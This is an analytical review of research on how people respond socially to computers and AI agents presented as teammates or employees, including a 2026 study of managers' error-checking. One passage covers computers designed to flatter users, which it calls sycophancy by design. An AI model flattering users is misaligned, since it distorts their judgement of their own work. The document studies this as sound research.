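The main result also leaves open whether seeing a computer as a colleague itself makes people defer. The shared evaluation made students feel more like teammates and conform more, but the feeling may not have caused the conformity. A student who expected a joint evaluation might have assumed that the evaluators wanted a joint answer, and compromised without feeling like a teammate. Nass and colleagues did not report whether the students who felt most like teammates also conformed most. The self-ratings do not settle the question, partly because the scales for cooperation and for openness to influence both included wanting to reach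 agreement with the computer and responding to its suggestions.

The students who conformed were deferring to the computer, but we can't tell whether they were over-relying on it. The computer's ranking was a reshuffled copy of the student's own, and Nass and colleagues scored the final rankings only for closeness to the computer's. A student with a sensible first ranking would probably have made it worse by moving toward the computer's, while a student with a poor one might have improved it by luck. Students also had no way to learn whether the computer's advice was any good. A designer who has watched an agent's screens succeed or fail in user tests has that information and might give it more weight than any feeling of being on the same team.

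Nass and colleagues argued that people already depend on their computer's performance in almost every task they do with it, so a company could bring out team effects just by making that dependence more noticeable. It would not need to change the software's advice. For a design agent, a line on the screen about hitting "our" sign-up target might be enough.

### Dominant and submissive computers

In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) varied a computer's manner while keeping its information the same. They used a personality test to classify 48 participants as dominant or submissive, then randomly assigned each to a dominant or submissive computer for the same kind of survival problem. The dominant computer made assertions, gave commands, displayed high confidence and always went first. The submissive one asked questions, made suggestions, displayed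 low confidence and went second. In Griffin's examples, the dominant computer told users they should "definitely" rate the flashlight higher, while the submissive one suggested that "perhaps" they should.

Participants recognised the two personalities easily, but on average they rated the computers about equally competent (F = 1.31) and about equally warm (F = 1.32). They preferred the computer whose personality, dominant or submissive, matched their own. When the personalities matched, participants rated the computer as more competent (F = 11.60, *d* ≈ 0.98) and warmer (F = 4.28, *d* ≈ 0.60), and they were more satisfied with their own performance.

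The machine's confidence appealed to some users and put off others, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. It put off the submissive users, whom psychologists describe as self-doubting and inclined to follow. They might seem the most likely to defer to an assertive agent, and they may do so even if they dislike it, since people sometimes follow a person they dislike. The 1995 paper can't show whether they did, because it reports only questionnaire ratings and not how far anyone changed their ranking.

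Both computers also gave opinions and reasons for them. The experiment varied how certain the advice sounded and who spoke first. Because no group had a computer that offered information without a recommendation, the experiment is evidence about the effect of a forceful manner, not of having opinions.

### The specialist television and the flattering computer

The team name had no detectable effect, but labels on television sets did. In an experiment that Griffin recounts, everyone watched the same two tapes, one of news stories and one of scenes from comedies such as *Cheers*. Half watched both on a set labelled "News and Entertainment Television". The other half watched the news on a set labelled "News Television" and the comedies on another labelled "Entertainment Television". Viewers of the specialist sets found the news more interesting, important, informative and disturbing, and the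 comedies more relaxing and somewhat funnier. They also rated the picture's clarity and colour higher.

Nass and Moon call this a premature cognitive commitment, meaning that people accept a label once and then stop questioning it. The label was not the only difference between the groups, because the specialist viewers used two televisions and the others used one. But changing televisions probably doesn't explain why the specialist viewers found the news more important and the comedy more relaxing.

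The results of the two label experiments are compatible because the labels implied different things. "Blue team" implied that the computer was on the students' side, but gave them no reason to think it knew anything about deserts. "News Television" implied that the set was good at news. Job titles for AI agents often imply both a relationship and skill. "AI teammate" mostly describes a relationship, while "senior brand designer" also implies skill. An experiment that compares an "AI designer" with an "AI tool" may therefore find an effect that comes from the implied skill and not from seeing the agent as a colleague.

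However, viewers never had to act on what they saw. Finding a news story more informative is close to trusting it more, but the experiment did not test whether viewers changed their minds about anything in the stories. Similarly, a designer might rate a layout more highly because a "typography specialist" produced it, but still replace it.

In *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people worked with a computer on a cooperative task and received sincere praise, flattery or neutral feedback. The flattery group knew the praise had no connection to how well they had done. They still reported a better mood than the neutral group, thought they had performed better, and rated the interaction and the computer more highly. Their responses resembled those of people who thought their praise was sincere.

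This is sycophancy by design, and it may affect how designers judge their own work in ways that matter more than how much they like the agent. A designer who overrates their work has less reason to look for faults, including in the parts the agent contributed. But praise could just as easily make someone more confident in their own judgement and less willing to take advice. Fogg and Nass measured mood and opinions, and neither shows whether praise would make a designer defer more or less.

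### Separating influence from liking

*How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), a follow-up on reciprocity, did measure behaviour. Its 76 participants first used a computer that appeared to search the web for them and returned either very useful or mediocre information. In a second, seemingly unrelated task, they could help a computer by comparing colours on the screen, and they chose how many comparisons to make. Half did this on the same computer as before and half on an identical one.

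After receiving good help, people made an average of 11.0 comparisons for the computer that had helped them and 5.9 for a different one, although the two machines were interchangeable. They also spent longer on the task, 104 seconds compared with 60. But working harder for a computer in return for its help is different from accepting its judgement. Fogg and Nass speculate that users may also be more likely to agree with an agent that has helped them, but their experiment did not test this.

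| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Teammate (1996) | Shared evaluation, team name | Ratings, and movement toward the computer's ranking |
| Personality (1995) | Dominant or submissive manner, match with the user | Ratings |
| Specialist television | Specialist or general label | Ratings |
| Flattery (1997) | Sincere praise, flattery or neutral feedback | Mood and ratings |
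| Reciprocity (1997) | Earlier help, same or different computer | Mood, and effort on the computer's behalf |

Only the teammate experiment measured whether people moved toward a computer's judgement, and the effect it found came from shared stakes, not from how the computer talked. The research on personality and flattery is closer to the everyday idea of an agreeable colleague, and it shows that people like such a computer and think well of it. Predicting deference from this requires assuming that people accept more from computers they like. That is plausible, because people often accept more from other people they like, but none of these experiments tested it.

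### When social rules lead people to resist

People do not defer to every colleague, so a theory that people apply human social rules to computers should also predict resistance. In the reciprocity experiment, people who had received mediocre help from a computer did lower-quality work for that computer than for a different one, which Fogg and Nass call retaliation. They measured quality by the number of correct comparisons, so the score may partly reflect how many comparisons people bothered to make. A personality mismatch had a milder effect, lowering users' ratings of the computer and of their own performance.

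Putting a computer on a team can also reduce its influence. Johnson and Gardner had 60 students work alone, on a team of people, or on a team that also included the computers, and gave each team a rival. Having a computer as a teammate had no overall effect, but students with more computer experience conformed less to the computer when it was on their team. Johnson and Gardner attribute this to the "black sheep effect", in which a group judges a deviant member more harshly because that member reflects on the group. A designer might treat an AI teammate this way if its generic taste seemed to make the whole team look bad.

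Johnson and Gardner had predicted the opposite, that a computer on the team would have more influence, and turned to the black sheep effect after seeing the data. One weakness of CASA is that it can explain either more conformity or less, because research on human groups has found both that people follow their teammates and that they turn against them. The theory makes a testable prediction only if researchers specify in advance which human rule applies and whether it should raise or lower conformity.

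### Predictions for a design agent

Applied to a design agent, the original experiments suggest the following predictions.

1. **A colleague label alone does little.** If a company renames its design tool a "coworker" and changes nothing else, designers will move about as far toward its recommendations as before. The prediction fails if the name leads them to infer shared stakes or special skill.

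2. **Shared stakes raise conformity.** A designer will move further toward the agent's choices if a bonus or review depends on the agent's work as well as their own. This should hold for bad recommendations as well as good ones, at least when the designer has no independent way to tell them apart.

3. **A specialist label raises perceived quality.** Designers will rate the same sign-up screen more highly if it comes from an "onboarding specialist" than from a "general design assistant". They may also accept it more often, but the television experiment gives no direct evidence of that.

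4. **Users like an agent whose personality matches their own.** Assertive designers will prefer an agent that states its views bluntly and think it more competent, while hesitant designers will prefer one that makes suggestions. Averaged over all designers, a blunt manner will make little difference to how competent the agent seems.

5. **Praise works even when users know it is automatic.** Designers will like a flattering agent more and think better of the work they did with it. The theory does not say whether they will then check its drafts less.

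6. **Social responses are strongest when attention is low.** A designer who is tired or juggling several projects will respond more socially than one who is concentrating on the decision. Knowing that the agent is software will offer little protection, and designers will often deny that the relationship affected them.

7. **Some agents will meet resistance.** Designers will put less effort into working with an agent that has recently let them down, and will think less of one whose manner clashes with theirs. If they see the agent as a team member who drags down the group's work, calling it a teammate could make them discount its advice more than they would discount a tool's.

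## Do those findings still hold for today's users and machines?

The students in the Stanford experiments used computers every day, but mostly for e-mail and word processing. A computer that commented on their work was new to them. Designers now routinely hold long conversations with software at work. If the social responses seen in the 1990s depended on surprise, several of the predictions for a design agent fail.

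### Are people still polite to computers?

People judge someone more kindly when that person asks "How did I do?" than when a third party asks about them. In 1994, Clifford Nass and colleagues tested whether this also holds for computers. A desktop computer taught students 20 facts about American culture, then gave and marked a 12-question test. It told every student that the same eight answers were right, and it praised its own teaching. The students then rated the session on adjectives such as "helpful" and "warm", some on the computer that had taught them and others on an identical one in the next room. The computer had no face or voice, called itself "this computer" and never mentioned feelings.

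In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment in the Netherlands with the original scripts and a modern desktop.

| | 1994 original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison | 20 | 132 |
| Average rating, same computer | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Average rating, different computer | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Spread of ratings, same computer | 2.0 | 2.2 |
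| Spread of ratings, different computer | 2.5 | 2.1 |

In 1994, students who answered on the teaching computer gave higher ratings than those who answered elsewhere, and their ratings varied less, as expected if many were telling the same white lie. Neither difference appeared in the replication. The gap between the average ratings was about 1.6 standard deviations in 1994 and −0.03 in the replication, with a margin of error from about −0.4 to 0.3. The replication may therefore have missed a small effect, but not one as large as the original.

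Reeves and Nass claimed that everyone responds socially to media, whatever their age or knowledge, and thirty years is far too short to change an evolved response. The replication is therefore strong evidence against an automatic, permanent response to any computer with social cues. But it did not test team effects, which depend on a different social rule, and its scripted tutor could not answer questions or defend claims. A designer who isn't polite to a desktop tutor might still defer to an agent that argues well.

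Heyselaar raises the possibility that participants were polite in both rooms. People now tend to assume that computers share data through the cloud, so participants may have expected the first machine to receive whatever they typed into the second. The average ratings fit this explanation, since both Dutch groups gave about the same rating as the polite group in 1994, although they may simply have liked the lesson more. A paper questionnaire would have helped settle this, but Heyselaar did not include one. *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) had found that people gave kinder ratings on the teaching computer than on paper.

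The original effect may also have been smaller than it looked, because an experiment with ten people per group is even more likely than the teammate experiment to overestimate an effect. A null result three decades later doesn't show whether the effect faded or was small all along.

### Robots and chatbots

Leichtmann and Nitsch tested the politeness idea with robots in 2020. Their 107 participants, students with a military background, each chatted for 90 seconds with Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. Pepper gestured, asked about pets and said it planned to paint the bare laboratory walls glitter-pink. Then either Pepper, a different robot or a tablet asked the student to rate the conversation and Pepper's likeability.

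Students felt more like they were with someone when Pepper asked the questions than when the tablet did (2.91 against 2.33 out of 5), but they didn't rate Pepper more kindly. Their ratings of Pepper's likeability averaged 3.05 when Pepper asked, 2.78 when the other robot asked and 3.09 on the tablet, and none of these differences was significant. With about 36 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The chat may also have been so pleasant that students had no need to tell white lies.

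Findings about a chatbot's writing style have held up somewhat better. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) repeats, with some changes, a 2019 experiment by Liebrecht and Van der Weegen on "conversational human voice", a personal and informal way of writing. The style still gave people more of a sense that someone was there, which in turn improved their attitude to the brand, but the effects were generally smaller than in 2019. It had no significant overall effect on how warm or competent the chatbot seemed. A chatty design agent may therefore still give designers more of a sense that someone is there, without making them think any better of its judgement.

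### Experienced users and computer teammates

The 1996 teammate experiment, in which a shared evaluation raised conformity but a team name did not, is more relevant to AI colleagues than the politeness research. *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction* (Johnson and Gardner, 2005) is the closest to a replication, using the same desert survival task and a text-rating task. Experienced students conformed less to a computer teammate, but this result emerged only when Johnson and Gardner split the 60 students by computer experience.

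The 28 experienced students enjoyed the desert task more on either kind of team than alone (6.1 with the computers on the team, 5.7 with people only, 4.4 alone). Johnson and Gardner interpret this as a sign that they accepted the computer as a teammate. But when the computer was on their team, these students rated its information lower (4.6, against 5.8 when their team was all human), and their final rankings were further from the computer's (a distance of 32.7, against 13.7). Johnson and Gardner conclude that experienced users react more negatively to a computer teammate than to human ones. The students never rated their human teammates, though, so the data show only that they judged a computer more harshly when it was on their team.

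The finding is fragile because it comes from a split that left about nine people in each group, and because the paper describes the key score inconsistently. The method section defines the score as the total amount students changed their answers, so a higher score would mean more influence. The results section treats it as distance from the computer's answer, so a higher score would mean less. The second reading fits the students' own reports better, since those with a computer teammate felt less open to its influence. Johnson and Gardner varied only team membership, so their result doesn't contradict the 1996 finding on shared evaluation.

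As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct rerun of the teammate experiment with a language model. *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on AI teammates with 905 people, but it examines what happens when people don't recognise the teammate as an AI, whereas people who open a design agent know that it is one.

A rerun would need more people and would need to vary the shared evaluation and the team name separately. Heyselaar calculates that comparing two groups requires 128 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation. The 1996 experiment had 56 students. With a language model, researchers could also give some participants good advice and others bad, to distinguish deference from over-reliance. Until someone runs such a study, the prediction that designers will conform more to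 an agent when they share its results rests mainly on the 1996 experiment.

### Does the effect wear off with use?

Heyselaar argues that the replication failed because people respond socially to a machine only while it is new. People responded socially to talking car navigation in 2005 and to a lost robot that asked for help in 2016, but not to robots in 2021. Children at first learned more from robot tutors than from ordinary lessons, but the advantage disappeared after three weeks. People who were asked to befriend a chatbot rated it lower on intimacy and likeability with each conversation.

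If this is right, designers will be most inclined to treat an agent as a colleague in their first few weeks with it, which is also when many people blog about it. Any deference that came from treating it that way would fade as designers got used to the agent, and a company would have less reason to worry about its long-standing users.

Some of the evidence doesn't fit. Heyselaar counts a text chatbot from 2003 among the technologies that were no longer novel, although few people had talked to one by then. Johnson and Gardner found social responses only among experienced users. They also cite their own earlier research, in which only experienced users warmed to a computer that flattered them.

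Findings from research on language models are also mixed. Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn (2025), in *Mind your manners*, measured the politeness of what 1,684 people typed to a conversational AI over a series of tasks. Politeness fell during the session, faster than in an existing set of conversations between humans. But it rose again briefly when a second task began, which looks more like people repeating a greeting at the start of each task than like novelty wearing off. After adjustment for other differences, people who used AI daily were slightly more polite than the rest, the opposite of what we would expect if politeness came from novelty.

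A design agent may also change while the designer is getting used to it. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) point out in *The User-In-Context Framework* that the original experiments tested single sessions with fixed machines. A chatbot with memory is different at the 500th exchange than at the 10th, partly because of what the user has told it. They cite research showing that users of Replika, a companion chatbot, came to trust it more over time. People who befriended a chatbot for an experiment showed the opposite trend, perhaps because they had not chosen to stay, as the Replika users had. A designer who has kept the same agent for a year is probably more like the Replika users.

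### Habits that people learn for machines

In *Building a Stronger CASA*, Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) accept that people respond to machines without thinking, but they doubt that people still do so using scripts meant for other people. A script is a learned routine for a familiar situation, such as ordering a beer in a bar. In the 1990s few people had a script for a computer that behaved socially, so they used the one they had for people. Fewer than 40% of American households owned a computer in 1997, but more than 80% did in 2016. Gambino and colleagues argue that people have now developed scripts specific to machines and can follow them just as mindlessly.

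This explanation is less reassuring about a long-used design agent than the novelty explanation. A designer may stop saying "please" to the agent without checking its work any more carefully. Accepting a calculator's answer is also a learned routine, and automation bias could replace politeness. The explanation is hard to test until someone specifies the new routines, because a habit of ignoring machines would fit it as well as a habit of obeying them.

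Some experiments suggest that people follow machines for reasons that aren't social. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four experiments by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni. In one, people answered trivia questions, saw an AI agent's answers and could then change their own. Those who found the agent more humanlike changed their answers less. In another, about moral choices such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges you, people liked a humanlike voice agent better but listened more to a robotic one. Scott-Sharoni attributes this to a tendency to see machines as more objective than people. In a driving simulator, participants did not consistently obey either kind of agent. These results count against the assumption, untested in the 1990s research, that people accept more from a computer they like.

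People can also treat an AI partner badly and still rely on it. In economic games, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that players were less fair, less trusting and less cooperative when ChatGPT made their partner's decisions. Yet players often handed their own decisions to ChatGPT, especially when the other player would not find out.

Polite wording may not have its usual effect when it comes from a machine. Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026), in *Talking Past the Machine*, compared 15,881 conversations between people and ChatGPT with 10,784 between people. They scored how closely each message resembled the one before in vocabulary, emotional tone and other features. Replies tended to resemble the previous message more when a person had used hedges and softeners in it, but less when ChatGPT had. This is only a correlation, and similar wording is not the same as agreement. Still, a design agent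 that says "perhaps we could remove a screen" may not get the response that a tactful colleague would.

In everyday use, people mostly stay in charge of the work they bring to a language model. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from April and May 2026 and classed 72% as led by the person, with the AI assisting. At every level of stakes, the most common response was to rework the output significantly. The share of conversations in which people used it unchanged fell from 21% for the most trivial tasks to 13% for the most serious.

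Slides were an exception, with Claude working alone or with minimal human input in 58.7% of conversations about creating presentation decks, compared with 18.2% overall. Shao and colleagues suggest that people hand over slides because errors are easy to catch and correct. Users may still have read every slide after the chat ended. An AI model also classified the conversations, and the team checked it against their own judgement on only ten conversations for each question. But if the figures are roughly right, people give the AI the most freedom on a typical design-agent task. Low stakes could explain this even if users don't see the AI as a colleague.

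### Voices, faces and the AI label

Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, put more weight on the machine's features and on differences between users. They class a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice and a humanlike shape as primary cues. They hold that any one of these, or responsiveness by itself, should be enough to produce a social response. They class written language as a secondary cue, which works better when it is warm and informal but often isn't enough.

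That makes it hard to predict how strongly people will respond socially to a text-based design agent, which has no face but replies to everything the user types. But if the vendor adds a voice or a face, social responses should become stronger, even in a designer who has used the agent for a year.

Some evidence supports this. In Lazebnik and colleagues' experiment, people stayed polite for longer when the AI's icon was a human face. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) summarises a small experiment in which 25 people were more polite to ChatGPT, and thought it more conscious, when they spoke to it than when they typed. But students were no more polite to Pepper, which had a face, a body and gestures, than to a tablet. Cues also can't explain why the politeness effect disappeared between 1994 and Heyselaar's replication, because the computer's words were almost the same both times. To explain that,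 Lombard and Xu would have to point to a change in the users.

Users also respond to being told that a partner is an AI. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues had 492 students trade answers to personal questions with an unseen partner. Either real students or Google's PaLM 2 model had written the partner's answers in advance. When the questions were intimate and participants believed they were talking to a person, they felt closer to the AI's characters than to the real students (4.48 against 3.85 on a nine-point scale). The AI's answers disclosed more about the characters' feelings and relationships.

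Participants who believed their partner was an AI felt less close to it than those who believed it was human (3.72 versus 4.17 on average, about a quarter of a standard deviation). They also wrote shorter answers. The paper's full title says that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", but the evidence for "only" is weak, because a test of whether the label changed the AI's advantage was not significant (p = 0.155). People who thought they were talking to an AI still felt about one point closer to it at the end than at the beginning.

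Like those participants, designers know that the agent is an AI. Kleinert and colleagues also planned to measure trust, as a sign of a relationship, with a game in which participants could send real money to the partner. Nearly half sent the maximum, which left too little variation to analyse, so the team dropped the measure. The experiment therefore does not show whether people who feel closer to an AI also trust it more.

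## Do professionals check AI work less when it is presented as a colleague's?

In the experiment by Kleinert and colleagues, students felt less close to a partner they believed was an AI than to one they believed was human. Some companies are trying to change such perceptions by giving AI agents names, job titles and places on the organisational chart. In an article for *Harvard Business Review*, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues write that leaders expect this to make the technology feel less foreign to workers, or to signal ambition to investors and customers. Emma Wiles, who studies AI and work at Boston University, heard two human resources executives recommend the practice at a conference as a way to raise productivity, according to The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026). She and three researchers at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) then tested how it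 affects the way managers review documents.

### How common "AI employees" are

Wiles and colleagues first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance, about 85% of them in the United States. Of these, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on an organisational chart or a "work chart", which shows who does which tasks. An executive at a logistics company called an agent with a job description and performance targets "technically an equivalent peer on your team".

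Among managers whose company lists AI agents on a chart, 51% said that leaders present AI as a teammate and 76% said that leaders present it as a tool, so many hear both. About 31% of these managers worked for firms with more than 10,000 employees, compared with 17% of other managers. They were also somewhat more likely to say that they review AI-generated content more thoroughly (66% against 59%). Wiles and colleagues used the experiment to test how well such managers actually review it.

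### No average effect

In January 2026, 857 of the managers returned for the experiment, in which human resources managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budgets. Wiles and colleagues excluded 44 who failed an attention check and analysed the other 813. Of these, 261 thought an AI tool had drafted the documents, 274 thought ALEX-3 had, and 278 thought a human called Alex had.

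Calling the AI an employee instead of a tool made almost no difference, on average, to how accurately managers identified errors. Managers in the AI-tool group found about 41% of the errors and had an average F1 score of 0.48. The AI-employee label changed that score by −0.004, with a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.03. This rules out an average decline of more than about 9%, but not a smaller one. The label also had no clear average effect on requests for further review or on how responsible managers felt.

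The managers checked the human employee's documents about as well as the tool's, with an F1 score 0.001 higher. This weakens an assumption behind the worry about AI colleagues, that people check a colleague's work less closely than a tool's output. Even if the managers had treated ALEX-3 exactly as they would a person, as CASA might suggest, they would have caught about as many errors.

Some managers may not have noticed the label. When asked afterwards who had drafted the documents, 76% of the AI-tool group answered correctly, compared with 89% of the AI-employee group. Wiles and colleagues rightly kept everyone in the analysis, because dropping people who misremembered could have made the groups less comparable. But including managers who never noticed the label would dilute any effect it had on the others. In offices, too, a job title in an onboarding email may not register with everyone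 who later reviews the agent's work.

The label did change at least one attitude. In the AI-tool group, 58% said they would be comfortable managing an AI employee, compared with 11 percentage points more among those who had just reviewed the work of ALEX-3, the AI employee. But managers did not want to give ALEX-3 the authority they would give a person. When asked how much independence an assistant like theirs should have, 43% of the AI-tool group recommended letting it make at least some decisions alone. The human-employee label raised this share by 23 points, while the AI-employee label raised it by about 6, an increase that could be due to chance.

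These results fit the prediction that calling an AI a colleague has little effect by itself, just as a team name had no detectable effect on students who worked with a computer in a 1996 study.

### Managers who already work with AI employees

The pattern was different among managers whose companies list AI agents on a chart. The table's first results column shows the average for the AI-tool group, and the next two show the change from that average under each of the other labels. Managers lost part of their reward for a costly request if they had already caught most of the errors.

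| Managers | Measure | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | F1 | 0.48 | −0.004 | +0.001 |
| All | Costly requests for another review | 46% | +2.6 points | −0.9 points |
| All | Accountability managers assigned to themselves | 59% | −1.7 points | −3.4 points |
| All | Accountability managers assigned to the AI | 14% | +3.2 points | no AI involved |
| Agents on chart | F1 | 0.44 | −0.069 | +0.052 |
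| Agents on chart | Costly requests for another review | 50% | +22.1 points | −13.7 points |
| Agents on chart | Accountability managers assigned to themselves | 51% | −9.3 points | +6.2 points |
| Agents on chart | Accountability managers assigned to the AI | 19% | +8.4 points | no AI involved |

The AI-employee label lowered these managers' F1 score by about 16%. Recall fell from 0.37 to about 0.30, so they would have found about 30 of every 100 errors instead of 37. Precision fell from 0.70 to about 0.62, so a larger share of the items they flagged were not errors. If the managers had only skimmed the documents and flagged the obvious mistakes, precision might have held steady or risen.

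Among managers at other companies, the AI-employee label raised the F1 score by 0.015, which is well within the margin of error. These managers made up about three quarters of the sample, so their small rise almost exactly cancelled the larger fall among the rest.

Wiles and colleagues argue that the label matters only when it is credible. A manager whose company has never listed an AI agent on its organisation chart may treat "AI employee" as marketing, while one who sees agents there every week may take it as a fact about how the organisation works. Nass and colleagues similarly suggest that a team name matters only when it leads people to infer something about their situation. If Wiles and colleagues are right, the label could have more effect as more companies list agents this way.

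The label also didn't make these managers treat the AI like a human employee. They assigned more responsibility to themselves when Alex was human than when ALEX-3 was an AI. Krass writes in *Adding AI to the Org Chart* that managers checked most carefully when told that a human had done the work. The estimates for managers at companies with listed agents fit that claim, but their F1 score was only 0.052 higher for the human employee than for the tool, and in a group this small the difference could be chance. Across all the managers, there was no such advantage.

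Wiles and colleagues also formally compared the AI employee with the human one, and found that having agents on the chart made the AI-employee label reduce F1 by a further 0.084. They had obtained the same figure with the tool as the baseline, because both comparisons use the same statistical model with a different reference group. The model also rests on the assumption that working at a company with listed agents makes no difference to how managers treat a human's work compared with a tool's. The comparison therefore restates the main result and adds no new evidence for it.

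### Could the result be chance?

The March 2026 draft of the study doesn't give the number of managers with listed agents in each group. If these managers made up 23% of those who finished the experiment, as they did in the survey, each group had about 60 of them. The published averages for the AI-tool group imply a similar number. The F1 score excludes people who flagged nothing, so perhaps 55 per group remained for the main result.

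The margins of error are correspondingly wide. The study's charts show 90% intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95%. The 95% interval for the difference between the two kinds of company runs from about −0.16 to −0.01 on the F1 scale, so the effect could be very large or trivial. Based on the standard errors, individual scores had a standard deviation of roughly 0.2, which makes the drop of 0.069 about a third of a standard deviation. An experiment with 55 people per group would miss a true effect of that size more often than it found it, and estimates that reach significance in such small groups tend to be too large.

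The results for these managers also differ in strength. The probability that chance alone would produce at least as large a difference between managers with and without listed agents is about 0.4% for requests for another review, 3% for the F1 score, 6% for the managers' own accountability and 7% for the AI's. Only the requests for another review would pass the simplest correction for making four comparisons, which divides the usual 5% threshold by four. The evidence is weakest for the two accountability measures, although a shift in responsibility is central to the explanation that Wiles and colleagues favour.

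It also matters whether the researchers had planned to examine this group before they saw the data, because dividing a sample in many ways will usually produce an apparent effect in at least one group. Bedard (2026), in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, submitted the experiment to a public registry on 6 January, and the registry published the entry on 9 January, the day managers began reviewing the documents. The entry names the three labels, five types of outcome and a planned sample of about 260 people per group. It lists field, frequency of reviewing and daily AI use as characteristics that random assignment will balance, but doesn't mention organisational charts. The full analysis plan is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether it included this split. Wiles and colleagues call the split their primary test of differences between managers, but say only that they registered the outcomes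 in advance.

They asked about organisational charts in the earlier survey, so the experiment could not have influenced the answers. They also tried dividing the sample by daily AI use, by whether the manager worked in technology, and by company size. None of these divisions produced the same combination of fewer errors caught, more requests for review and less responsibility, so the chart is less likely to be just a sign of a big company or enthusiasm for AI.

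But companies were not randomly assigned to put agents on their charts, and their managers may differ in ways these checks don't cover. For example, 43% of respondents in companies with listed agents were at the lowest of three levels of management, compared with 30% elsewhere. A junior manager might assume that someone above them will recheck the documents, particularly if the company itself has assigned the AI to the team.

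The finding for companies with listed agents is therefore plausible but needs to be replicated in a larger sample. The evidence against a large average effect is stronger, because it uses the whole sample and compares the groups as they were randomly assigned.

### "You used an AI tool"

The label changed the manager's role as well as what the AI was called. The AI-tool group was told, "To draft the budget documents, you used an AI tool," which makes the manager the author. In the AI-employee group, ALEX-3 had drafted the documents and the manager was only reviewing them. Someone may check their own draft more closely than a subordinate's, whether or not the subordinate is an AI.

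Wiles explains the result partly in these terms. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, she says she would read an email drafted by ChatGPT before sending it because her name is at the bottom. The link between her name and the work is weaker with an AI employee.

The human-employee group partly tests whether authorship or time on the team is enough to make people careless, since Alex had also drafted the documents and been on the team for six months. Managers did not miss more errors in Alex's work. But authorship may matter more when the author is an AI that the company has chosen, because the manager may assume that someone else has tested it. A fourth group, told that an AI tool installed by their department had produced the drafts, would have separated the effect of the job title from the effect of authorship.

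This limits how far the experiment applies to a designer who works directly with an AI. The designer in the sign-up case gives the agent instructions, looks at several versions and edits the result, so "you used an AI tool" describes the work fairly well even if the company calls the agent a coworker. The AI-employee condition is more like the situation of a head of design who receives finished screens from an agent that another department set up. If the label does make people check less, it's more likely to affect the head of design than the designer.

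ALEX-3 was also a subordinate, not a peer. Managers are used to checking their direct reports' work, and may feel less entitled to check an equal's line by line. ALEX-3 also never defended its choices.

### Checking less without trusting more

Greater trust in ALEX-3 does not seem to explain why managers in companies with listed agents caught fewer errors. If they had trusted it more, they should have been more willing to approve its work without a second reviewer, but they were less willing. About 72% made the costly request for another review, compared with 50% of those told that a tool had drafted the documents. The label also did not make managers more confident about signing off on the documents.

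Managers benefited from making a costly request only if their review had been poor, so those who believed they had been thorough had good reason not to make one. The share who made the right choice, asking after a poor review or declining after a good one, was about 17 percentage points higher under the AI-employee label than under the AI-tool label. Perhaps managers in the AI-employee group knew they had been less careful. But most of them caught fewer than half of the errors, so asking more often would in itself have made more of their choices right, which explains some of the difference.

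The managers checked the AI's work less themselves, but they wanted to pass the job to someone else rather than simply accept the work. This differs somewhat from the deference that critics of AI colleagues have in mind. Wiles told HCAMag that such managers are "kicking it down the road" because they feel the work is already not their job.

Managers also described this attitude in interviews. Krass reports that one manager told the researchers about an agent called Kevin, and said that when something goes wrong, people ask why Kevin made a mistake. Wiles speculated in a *New York Times* article, republished by The Star, that managers blame errors by AI employees on the technical team or on the executives who wanted AI employees.

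The measured shift seems more modest than these remarks suggest. Even under the AI-employee label, managers at companies with listed agents gave themselves about 42% of the accountability and the AI about 27%. Because they divided up the accountability after finishing the review, their answers don't show that feeling less responsible made them less careful. Some may have reviewed badly for another reason and then assigned themselves less of the responsibility.

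How much harm the missed errors do depends on whether someone catches them later. The experiment had no second reviewer, but at work a colleague who receives the documents might find the errors the manager missed, which would take extra time. Matthew Kropp, one of the BCG researchers, describes this as passing the buck and creating more work for somebody else (quoted in Rogelberg (2026), *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*). But a second reviewer who assumes the manager has already checked the documents may also check them lightly and miss the same errors.

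### Why some accounts say 18%

The study's draft reports that managers identified 16% fewer errors when the AI was presented as an employee, but two BCG summaries give the figure as 18%. These are *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarises a *Harvard Business Review* article, and *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026), which summarises a piece in *The Wall Street Journal*.

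The two figures probably describe different measures. The 16% is the fall in F1, which also counts false alarms:

0.069 / 0.44 ≈ 16%

The number of errors caught corresponds to recall, which fell by slightly more:

0.071 / 0.37 ≈ 19%

That is close to 18%, but rounding in the published figures cannot account for the remaining difference of one percentage point. BCG may have used a slightly different analysis or an earlier version of the data, but neither summary explains the calculation.

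More seriously, both summaries attribute the effect to a study of more than 1,200 managers without saying that it appeared only among those whose companies list AI agents on their org charts. Although 1,261 people answered the survey, only 813 counted in the experiment, and the decline comes from comparing groups of about 60. Rogelberg also describes the result as though it held for everyone. A company that doesn't list AI agents could easily conclude that renaming its software would make its staff catch nearly a fifth fewer errors, but the study found no sign of this at such companies.

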